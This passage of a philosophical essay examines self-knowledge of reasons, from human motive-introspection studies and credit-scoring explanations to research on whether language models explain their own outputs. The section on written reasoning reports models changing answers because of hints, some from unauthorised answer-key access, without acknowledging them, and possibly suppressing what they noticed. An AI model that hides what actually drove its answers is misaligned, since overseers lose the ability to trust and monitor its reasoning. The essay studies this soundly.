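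In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Carlson and others extended this work to five experiments with 2,191 people. People's reports of their motives again agreed closely with their choices, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the experimenters changed how much people cared about others, the reports changed to match. Someone who based her report only on thinking of herself as generous would have missed the change, although she might have noticed that she was now choosing differently.

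In the experiments, people whose motives departed from their own standards also tended to misreport how much they had wanted to help others. Davidson's nephew could easily make this mistake. His sister has no such standard to live up to when she judges his motives, so she may judge them better than he does, even if most people know their own motives better than observers do.

### Who decides which answer is right

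In all these studies, researchers scored people's reports against a model of their behaviour. Morris and colleagues calculated the fitted weights from the options and choices alone, and the observers had seen all of these. The observers therefore had the evidence they needed, but they couldn't work out nine weights from 100 tables by eye. An observer using the researchers' software would have scored perfectly, because the score measured agreement with the software's results.

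The comparison therefore assumes that a well-equipped outsider can find out how much each attribute counted without asking the chooser. It shows that choosers have another way to find this out, which works better than unaided observation. It couldn't show that choosers know anything about their choices that an outsider couldn't find out, because the researchers would have scored any such knowledge as a mistake or not scored it.

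The model assumes that Anna's weights stay the same and that the attributes do not affect one another. If she minds traffic only when a home is small, or stops caring about kitchens halfway through, she could get a lower score for an accurate report. Morris and colleagues accept that their models miss some of what people do, and conclude that the scores probably understate people's accuracy, which is reasonable if the model's errors are random. They also tested the model on simulated choosers whose weights they had set, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly. But the simulated choosers followed one of the methods that the model allows for, and real people may not.

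One way to decide between a chooser and the model when they disagree is to test which better predicts the chooser's later choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had 239 people make 14 choices among sets of three homes, report their weights, and come back a day or two later to choose again. Weights fitted to the first session's choices predicted 93 per cent of them, while the weights people reported predicted 82 per cent. For the second session's choices, the figures were 84 per cent and 82 per cent. Most of the model's advantage in the first session had come from being fitted to the choices it was predicting, so the chooser may well be right where the two disagree.

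Cash and Oppenheimer found weaker agreement between reported and fitted weights, with average correlations of about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, because Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights across people for each attribute. When they simulated people who chose exactly as their reported weights implied, the correlations still reached only 0.59 to 0.65, so real people came closer to perfect self-knowledge than 0.5 suggests.

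### Influences that are not in the table

The table listed the attributes that might matter, and choosers had to report how much each one had mattered. The stocking shoppers had no such list, and a list of the stockings' qualities would not have included their position on the display. A person might know exactly how much size counted in her choice of a home without realising that a sunny photograph had influenced her. Morris and colleagues agree that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has pointed out the attribute to them.

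Telling people to attend to how they were choosing may also have made them more accurate than usual. Cash and Oppenheimer warn that studies with 100 or more choices tire people and lead them to rely on one attribute, which is easy to report afterwards. Morris and colleagues can reply that people who used several attributes also described their weights well, but those people had the same instruction and table.

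Individual scores ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, since each score depends on only nine attributes. The researchers also tested people's attention and reasoning and asked how much insight they thought they had into themselves, but none of these measures reliably predicted accuracy. An outsider therefore can't identify the people who know their own weights by asking how sure they are. With nothing else to go on, she should usually believe the chooser over another observer, although the chooser will sometimes be less accurate.

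### Whether weights are reasons

Anna's motivating reason for taking home A is that it is larger. The weight of 0.8 measures how much size counts for her against everything else, and is not a further consideration that she acts on. Whatever made size count so much for her may not be one of her reasons either. In an example from Sandis, Professor Moody believes he grades essays purely on merit, but his mood affects what he sees in them. A reference to Julio Iglesias that strikes him as pedestrian today might have seemed imaginative yesterday. Sandis holds that Moody's reasons are the merits and faults he finds, and that his mood only explains why he finds them. Someone could work out how much weight Moody gives to style and structure without discovering that his moods affect his grading.

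A fitted weight also doesn't prove that an attribute was one of the chooser's reasons, because the model gives weight to whatever predicts the choices, whether or not the chooser saw it as counting in favour of an option. Kitchens might influence a tenant's choices in the way poor grades influenced Setiya's law student, and they would then be only explanatory reasons for those choices. This is unlikely for most people in these studies, because they named the same attributes when the researchers asked what they had cared about.

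Even when the weights reflect a person's reasons, they explain little about them. Anna may want a large home so that her mother can move in, or to impress her colleagues, and she might make the same 100 choices either way. Someone who asked her "Why?" again, as Anscombe did with the man at the pump, could learn which it was. An outsider who couldn't ask would need to see her make different choices, perhaps between a large home far from her colleagues and a smaller one near them with a spare room on the ground floor.

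Ruth and her friend disagree about how much her curiosity counted compared with her wish to protect her sister, which is much like a disagreement about a weight. But Ruth opened only one letter, and nobody can estimate weights from a single choice. To estimate it as these researchers would, the friend would have to watch Ruth decide whether to open dozens of her sister's letters, some of which looked alarming and some merely private.

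## A refused loan and whether a model without self-knowledge has reasons

A bank can look up the weights in its own credit-scoring model instead of estimating them from the model's decisions. It can therefore explain a decision exactly, even though the model may be unable to explain what it does. It is unclear, however, whether the bank's explanation gives a reason that the model had.

Suppose Elena applies for a loan from a bank whose model refuses anyone who scores below 600. Every applicant starts with 610 points. The model adds 2 points for each $1,000 of annual income and 4 for each year in the applicant's current job. It subtracts 3 points for each percentage point of debt relative to income and 20 for each payment missed in the past two years. Elena earns $40,000, has been in her job for eight years, has debts equal to 40 per cent of her income and has missed two payments in the past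 two years. Her score is 610 + 80 + 32 − 120 − 40 = 562, so the model refuses her.

### Two ways to explain the refusal

The average applicant earns $50,000, has debts of 30 per cent, has missed one payment and has been in the same job for five years. That gives a score of 620, which is 58 points more than Elena's. Feature attribution divides this gap among the inputs. When a score simply adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight times the difference between Elena's figure and the average:

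- Income: 2 × (40 − 50) = −20
- Debt: −3 × (40 − 30) = −30
- Missed payments: −20 × (2 − 1) = −20
- Years in job: 4 × (8 − 5) = +12

Debt lowered Elena's score the most, but that result depends on whom the bank compares her with. If the bank compared her with other refused applicants, whose debts averaged 50 per cent, her debt would count as raising her score by 30 points.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. Buijsman (2026) describes methods that search for the input closest to the original that would have changed the model's response. Elena is 38 points short. To get the loan by changing only one figure, she would need $19,000 more income, about 13 percentage points less debt, no missed payments or nine and a half more years in her job. Comparing the sizes of these changes requires a common scale, such as how much applicants usually differ.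 If incomes typically vary by $20,000, debts by 10 points, missed payments by one and time in a job by five years, the smallest change that would get Elena the loan is the increase in income, even though debt did most to lower her score.

Even this may mislead her, because the calculation holds her debt fixed as a percentage of her income while her income rises. If Elena earned $48,500, her $16,000 debt would be only 33 per cent of her income, and a raise of about $8,500 would be enough.

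### What is harder in a deep network

Anyone can check Elena's score by hand. But in *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine an applicant called Lucie, who cannot get a mortgage because a system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each combine numbers from the layer before. It has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 weighted connections, and takes in about 100,000 numbers about Lucie. The bank can show her every calculation but still can't tell her whether her income, her late card payments or her interest in French film made the difference.

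In such a network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no single weight describes it. The SHAP method deals with this by borrowing a rule for sharing costs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) explains the rule with a taxi ride. Alice would pay $10 alone and Bob would pay $15, but together they pay $20. If Alice books first, Bob adds $10 to the fare, and if Bob books first, Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. SHAP treats the inputs as passengers and the score as the fare, although with many inputs it can only approximate the shares.

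Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on cases similar to the one in question. Babic and colleagues object that the result is a rationalisation, since a linear model that fits the network's behaviour near one refused applicant will not fit it near another. This is a good reason not to apply Lucie's explanation to her neighbour, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong about Lucie.

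### Zerilli's argument from human decisions

Researchers used LIME, a tool for explaining model predictions, to show that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli restates this finding as reasoning in which the network believes that snow indicates a wolf, sees snow and concludes that the animal is a wolf. He argues that explanations of this form are often enough to judge a model's decision.

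He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we use what its parts are for, as we might consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, ascribe to it the beliefs and goals it ought to have, and expect it to act on them. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett counts anything we can usefully predict this way as an intentional system.

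Zerilli's argument can be set out as follows:

1. A machine that takes over a person's job should meet the same standard of explanation as the person, unless something special about the machine requires a different one.
2. We usually accept a person's explanation of a decision if it states a few beliefs and aims and lets us predict similar decisions.
3. Explainable AI can provide statements of this kind about a model.
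4. Such statements are therefore often enough for judging whether the model's decision was justified.

He claims only that something in a model can play the part that beliefs play when we interpret a person, not that models literally have beliefs. A parole model's "beliefs" would include the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned, such as that older prisoners with serious offences are high-risk. He also accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. A medical model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well, but nobody should rely on that pattern without knowing that hospitals treat these patients more aggressively.

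*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects to the comparison with people. People who give a reason for a decision often then regulate themselves to live up to it. A loan officer who tells Elena that debts above 35 per cent are too high has given herself a rule, and may feel bound to apply it to the next applicant. Explaining a scoring model's decision does not change the decisions it makes later.

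Zerilli's emphasis on prediction raises another difficulty. He discusses a parole model that receives no information about race but uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores quite well, and Zerilli calls it partly misleading but still valuable. It is valuable as a warning about the model's effects, but it is wrong about what the model used, since changing only a prisoner's recorded race would leave the score the same.

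Researchers can run such tests inside a network too. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that associates a network's units with the propositions they support. When the researchers intervened on the network based on these associations, its behaviour changed as they expected. This is much better evidence of what produced an output than prediction alone, though it does not settle whether what they found should be called "reasons".

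Elena's model is a poor candidate for the intentional stance because we can already predict every score it will give from the sum it computes. Saying that it believes people in debt are bad risks would not improve those predictions. Dennett thought the stance unwarranted for an alarm clock, and Zerilli agrees that simple models can be explained without mentioning beliefs. Zerilli's argument for the stance is about networks like SmartCredit, where nobody can follow the sum.

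### Reasons for the person who must decide

Zerilli focuses on people like Elena, who want to know whether a decision about them was justified. In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Baum and colleagues (2022) focus on the person who acts on a model's advice. In their example, a manager called Herbert follows a hiring system's recommendation to reject April, a Black woman, without knowing that it is based on her race and gender.

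Baum and colleagues hold that someone should be responsible when a decision wrongs a person, because April deserves someone to blame and because the prospect of blame makes people careful. If the system decides alone, there may be nobody to blame, since its developers may have been unable to foresee the bias. A human should therefore usually make the final decision. But people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he doesn't know that by the same act he is discriminating against her, and he can't find out unless he knows what the recommendation was based on.

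Herbert also needs an explanation when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he thinks April is one of the three best applicants and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If he can't tell which, it would be arbitrary either to follow the system or to overrule it.

Baum and colleagues think an explanation by reasons would help Herbert most, because it would show what part each fact played. Suppose April went to Yale, but only because her mother bribed the university. The bribe might only cancel the credit she gets for Yale, or it might also count against her as a sign of bad character. Herbert could accept the first and reject the second. A counterfactual explanation, that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, does not show him which part the bribe played.

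Baum and colleagues loosen the usual definition of a motivating reason so that these count as the system's own reasons even if it isn't aware of anything. A piece of information is one of the system's reasons if it plays the right part in determining the output. By that definition, Elena's debt was the model's main reason for refusing her the loan.

### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that neither of the two main families of theories about reason explanations supports Zerilli or Baum and colleagues. The first family explains acting for a reason by the agent's causal states or dispositions. Graff accepts that models have such states, but finds it unclear how these could amount to treating something as counting for or against a decision. According to the second family, a reason explanation shows why the decision seemed worth making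 from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about this, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff denies that opaque models, or the methods that explain them, meet these conditions. He recommends calling the results causal explanations, because talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of a model and rely on it too heavily.

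If Elena asks a loan officer why her debt matters, the officer might say that people with heavy debts often fail to repay, and that the bank can't lend if it loses its money. If she asks the same question about the model, the only answer is that someone gave debt a weight of −3, perhaps after studying past loans. That explains where the weight came from, but it doesn't show that the model saw anything wrong with debt or cared whether anyone repaid.

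Graff can agree with Baum and colleagues on every fact about the model and still disagree with them about its reasons. Baum and colleagues require only that a piece of information play the right part in producing the output, while Graff requires that the system also take it to favour the output. If Setiya was right that poor grades were not the law student's reason for quitting, it is hard to see how Elena's debt could be the model's reason for refusing her, since the student at least had a view about what his grades were worth.

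Herbert would also lose little if Graff is right. He could learn from a causal explanation that a degree from Yale raises an applicant's score by 15 points unless there was a bribe, and that a bribe lowers it by a further 10. He would then know what he is doing if he follows the recommendation, and could decide for himself whether a mother's bribe should count against her daughter. The argument of Baum and colleagues shows that Herbert needs to know what affected the output and how, but not that the system had reasons.

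### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues would stop looking for a model's motivating reasons and ask only whether there are good normative reasons for its decisions. They compare this to an appeal judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without investigating what really moved the trial judge. People also trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it works. Understanding doesn't always produce trust either, since a perfectly transparent rule for allocating organs would be less trustworthy if it penalised patients who drove red sports cars.

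Some of a model's decisions can be judged without looking inside it. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that puts 50 White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties in a queue for kidneys. The order is hard to defend however the algorithm arrived at it. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) also doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from a right to explanation.

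However, a justification can succeed even when the model has gone wrong. Suppose a network refused Elena because of her postcode. Her debts and missed payments might still justify the refusal, so the bank could defend it honestly. The network would also refuse her neighbour, who has no debts, and lend to someone across town with finances just like Elena's. Babic and colleagues could answer that the bank must justify its decisions as a whole, and that their pattern would show the effect of postcodes. But to find that pattern, the bank has to discover what the network responds to, which is part of explaining it. Babic and colleagues accept that causes sometimes matter. They note that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal, and that a racial imbalance in who receives treatment may be unacceptable if it arises because doctors miss the illness in Black patients. A justification also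 doesn't tell Elena what she could change before she applies again.

Cappelen and Dever point out that people explained one another's actions for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. They reasonably conclude that nobody needs to know a system's internal structure to explain what it does. They are also tempted to say that such knowledge is irrelevant, but that goes too far, because the bank's best explanation of Elena's score comes directly from the model's internal weights. People can explain one another without knowing about neurons partly because they can ask each other questions, and Elena's model cannot answer questions.

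Cappelen and Dever also argue that there can be no reasons without meaning. Lucie points to one unit in SmartCredit, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what the number shows about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever look for meaning outside the network, in how people trained it and what they use it for. SmartCredit's output is about credit because its programmers trained it to match the scores of human credit assessors. With different training data, the same program might have predicted people's favourite films.

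### Acting for reasons without self-knowledge

There are reasons why Elena's model produced a score of 562. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, says a robot's programming and surroundings together explain what it does. The question is whether a robot can also act on considerations that it sees as counting in favour of what it does.

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, start from Anscombe's claim that agents know without observation what they are doing and why. They imagine a man who uses an AI tool to draw part of a picture. If someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can say only that the tool rendered it like that. A sailor who doesn't know why he is hauling a rope can refer the question to his captain, but the man can't refer it to the tool, because the tool is not conscious and cannot give or receive reasons. Similarly, a loan officer who tells Elena only that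 the computer refused her has not passed her question to anyone who can answer it. The officer could refer it to the managers who chose the model, who might have an answer.

This explains why a model is a poor substitute for a colleague, but it doesn't show that something must be able to take part in such exchanges to have reasons. Animals seem to have reasons without that ability. Anscombe herself thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it cannot express one.

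List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a view of agency that requires neither speech nor self-knowledge. On this view, an intentional agent pursues goals based on how it represents the world. List thinks Dennett made agency depend too much on the interpreter by coming close to saying that anything we can usefully interpret as an agent is one. If ascribing beliefs and goals to a system successfully explains its behavior, List takes that as evidence that the system is an agent, just as successful explanations in physics are evidence that gravity exists. The evidence is strongest when we can't explain the behavior any other way. A system that runs on an algorithm can still be an agent, since humans are agents and run on neurons.

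List adds a test of whether such a state controls an action. The system would not have acted as it did without the state, and with the state it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. He thinks many AI systems may qualify as agents, and cites research that found units in language models that track places and dates. Elena's model does not qualify by his standard. Her debt affected the score, but the model has no goal that would make the debt a reason to refuse her. Zerilli similarly concedes that a parole model only reproduces the responses it learned in training, whereas a thermostat works to bring a room back to 22 degrees whenever it gets too cold.

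Dennett spoke of reasons in much simpler cases than List's. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and so gets all the food that its foster parents bring. Dennett called such a reason a "free-floating rationale", because it explains the behaviour although the chick does not represent it. Chicks that pushed the eggs out survived more often, so natural selection favoured the behaviour. If the bank set the weight on debt by studying past loans, there is a comparable reason why debt lowers Elena's score. However, people at the bank can represent this reason, and may have chosen the weight because of it.

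Dennett calls these reasons, so he allows that there can be a reason for what something does even if it has no self-knowledge. But the chick does not push out the eggs in the light of the advantage it will gain, so the advantage is not its motivating reason. The cat, by contrast, changes its path if the bird hops to another branch and stops stalking if the bird flies away. Anyone watching can work out what the cat is after, much as Anscombe proposed to test the man at the pump. But if Elena's bank began to lose money on people who had been in the same job for years, her model would go on awarding 4 points for each of those years until somebody changed the weight.

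## A language model that explains its own decisions

The scoring model that refused Elena a loan cannot produce an explanation of its decision, but a language model usually produces one that sounds sensible when someone asks why it gave an answer. A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it generates the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can measure what happens inside the network and sometimes compare the explanation with the computation that led to the answer.

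### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024 by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens.

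The traced computation had two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other found only the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model's explanation was right that it had added 6 and 9, but nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying the 1.

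To trace these routes, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude using units that are easier to interpret, called features. A feature might respond whenever a number ends in 9. The researchers then mapped how the features influenced one another in producing the answer. Since the map describes the imitation, they tested it by altering activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Only the last digit changed each time, as one would expect if Claude worked out the tens digit separately.

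The researchers also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active when Claude had not been asked to add anything. Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude gave the year as 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude's explanation differs from its computation because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add as training adjusted its connections until its answers were right. Like the stocking shoppers, it gave the explanation most people would find plausible.

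Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by turning it like the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that uses several circles at once. To add 6 and 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10. These are 0, 4 and 4, and together they help determine that the answer is 14. The models may use different methods, or these may be different descriptions of much the same method, since a circle with ten positions tracks the last digit just as Claude's second route does. Looking inside a model therefore does not always give an outsider a single correct description of what it did.

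### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that we should expect such mistakes. When a model explains an earlier answer, it runs again and produces more text, without using a record of the connections and activity that produced the answer. If it has no access to that information, its explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He thinks they can still help people evaluate an answer, but wants chatbots to warn users that these statements do not explain what the model did.

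Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. This shows the risk of relying on a model to check its own output, though the lawyers had asked about the cases, not about how the model had come up with them.

Sarkar's argument depends on the claim that the model has no access to the relevant information. In the networks that Lindsey and colleagues studied, some layers carry information from earlier points in the text to later ones, so a trace of how Claude computed 95 might still be available when it starts to explain. Even without such a trace, a model might describe itself correctly, because the same network produces the answer and the explanation, and a preference stored in its connections could affect both. Experiments can test whether models' explanations do depend on what produced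 their answers.

### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text might be more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

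Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. One hint presented the answer as a Stanford professor's choice, and another as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A third hid the answer in a label attached to the question, a fourth presented it as the one the automatic grader expected, and a fifth presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth moved the wrong answer to first place in the list and rarely had any effect.

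The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A judge, which was itself a language model, decided that the reasoning had acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not do consistently better. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. The two methods disagreed most about some of the hints:

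| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in a label | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an influence while denying or ignoring its effect, so the stricter figures are probably more reliable, though still rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent by this measure, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the judges had different standards.

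Young also found that keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models suppress what they have recognised. The gap is weak evidence of suppression, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

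Stronger models have since replaced most of those in these studies. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the written reasoning of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, reflected its subsequent behaviour well. This makes the reasoning useful for predicting what the model will do next, but does not show that it mentions everything that influenced the model. A person can likewise announce a plan and carry it out without saying, or knowing, what led her to adopt it.

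### Reporting weights that nobody had written down

Models can also report influences that nobody has described to them. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested this with choices much like those Morris and colleagues had given to people. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing a flat to buy. For each character, they gave five features of the options random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

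After this training, GPT-4o made new choices for each character, and the researchers calculated the weights that best fitted those choices. The calculated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the random weights, so the model had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, where the model could not look back at its choices, the researchers asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights calculated from its choices.

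Common sense about what people like explains very little of the trained model's accuracy in describing its own choices. It could have helped, because GPT-4o had not learned the random weights perfectly and may have kept some of its original preferences, such as for large flats. The researchers therefore put the same questions to GPT-4o as it was before the training. Its answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the weights the trained model was using.

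Next, the researchers trained the model to give correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74, not far below the best results for people. This training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had left to the model. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because the model probably used it to make these choices.

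The comparison with the original GPT-4o does not show that the trained model knew anything an observer could not have found out. The original model had never seen the choices, and an observer who had seen them could have calculated the weights, as the researchers did. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the trained model introspected. They point out that training it to choose by certain weights may also have given it a tendency to report those weights correctly without introspection.

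### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared models with observers in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would say, such as the second letter of its reply. If the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and asked both to predict the first model's replies to new kinds of question.

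Llama 70B, a model made by Meta, predicted its own replies correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. Greater ability doesn't explain Llama's advantage, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies more accurately than Llama did, by 49.4 per cent to 36.6 per cent. More examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped GPT-4o, whose accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

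The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, without telling it what it would now say. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would reply and then reads off the second letter. Jane Heal thought people predict a friend's answer to a sum in a similar way, by doing the sum themselves. A model is the ideal simulator of itself, whereas GPT-4o goes wrong about Llama wherever the two would answer differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a similar worry, that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because the two differ. In that case,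 another model similar enough to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself.

Even if self-simulation counts as introspection, it lets a model predict what it would say but not identify why. The models' advantage over outside predictors also disappeared where an outsider would find it most useful. Llama predicted whether it would give in when a user questioned its answer with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 per cent. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

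### What makes an accurate report more than a lucky one

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) returned to the invented characters, using models whose internal activity they could examine. They count a report as introspective only if it is accurate, and accurate because of the process it describes. A "correct confabulator" would meet only the first condition, like a person who names her real motive by luck.

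The researchers trained the model Qwen3-32B on the characters' choices and never on reports. Early in training, its choices followed the random weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So at the early stage, the researchers could tell from the choices what the model was giving weight to, but the model mostly could not report it. Some smaller models did worse and tended to report the opposite of the weights they used. Qwen3-32B's early reports were much more accurate when it could write out its reasoning first. It might have used this reasoning to imagine some choices and infer its preferences from them.

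The researchers then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that chose just as well but reported inaccurately. The network has 64 layers, which process the text in turn. In the accurate models, the newly trained connections in layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate models, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts that produce reports to use it.

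An experiment on a smaller model supports this. The model could not report its weights when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced it to store the preferences early. This is good evidence against Sarkar's general claim, since the reports seem to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the evidence covers only five weights per character, and the researchers can use their measure to distinguish groups of models, not to determine reliably whether a particular model is a correct confabulator.

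Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard. They count a model as introspecting only if its report comes from a representation *of* its own internal state, as when a person thinks "I was only guessing". They re-examined an experiment by Lindsey, who had added the pattern for a concept directly to a Claude model's internal activity and found that the model could sometimes tell. They ran a similar experiment on four other models, and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in those trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

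*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the results on models' special access to their own states as mixed. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites a finding that models are no better at judging the randomness setting for their own output than for other models' output. But a report can be useful without meeting Singh and colleagues' standard. Someone who wants to know why the model chose a flat for Macbeth needs a report that depends on the weights, whether or not the model also represents itself as having them. People may not always meet the standard either. Singh and colleagues mention a view that a person finds out whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain, not by inspecting her mind.

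### What researchers can do with a model that nobody can do with Ruth

Researchers can run experiments on a language model that would be hard or impossible to run on a person. Young could give a model the same question with and without a hint, and the second run had no memory of the first. Ruth's friend cannot take Ruth back to the morning when the letter arrived, change the envelope and see whether she opens it. Plunkett and colleagues could ask about preferences in one conversation and observe choices in another, whereas a person who has just explained her choice may take care to choose consistently afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues could switch off one part of a model's computation and leave most of the rest alone.

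These considerable advantages do not make a model transparent. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their maps gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The imitation network leaves part of Claude's activity unexplained, and people have to decide what each feature stands for. Repeated runs can show that a professor's opinion changed a model's answer, but not whether the model treated the opinion as evidence or was just more likely to repeat an answer it had read.

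### When a mechanism is evidence of a reason

That last distinction matters because an outsider could know everything about how Claude reached 95 without knowing any of its reasons for giving that answer. Suppose a child answers 95 because her teacher asked for the sum and the sum is 95. A neuroscientist who found that her brain works out the size and the last digit separately would have learned how she adds, but would not have found another reason for her answer. She could be wrong about her method and still be right about her reason. Claude's mistake about carrying the 1 is therefore weaker evidence about reasons than it may seem, since the researchers had asked how it got the answer, not why it gave it.

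A mechanism is better evidence of a reason when one of its steps supports the output as a premise supports a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that features for pre-eclampsia were active inside the model before it answered, although nobody had mentioned the condition. When they suppressed those features, its most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of a bile duct or gallbladder disorder, the other illness it had represented as possible.

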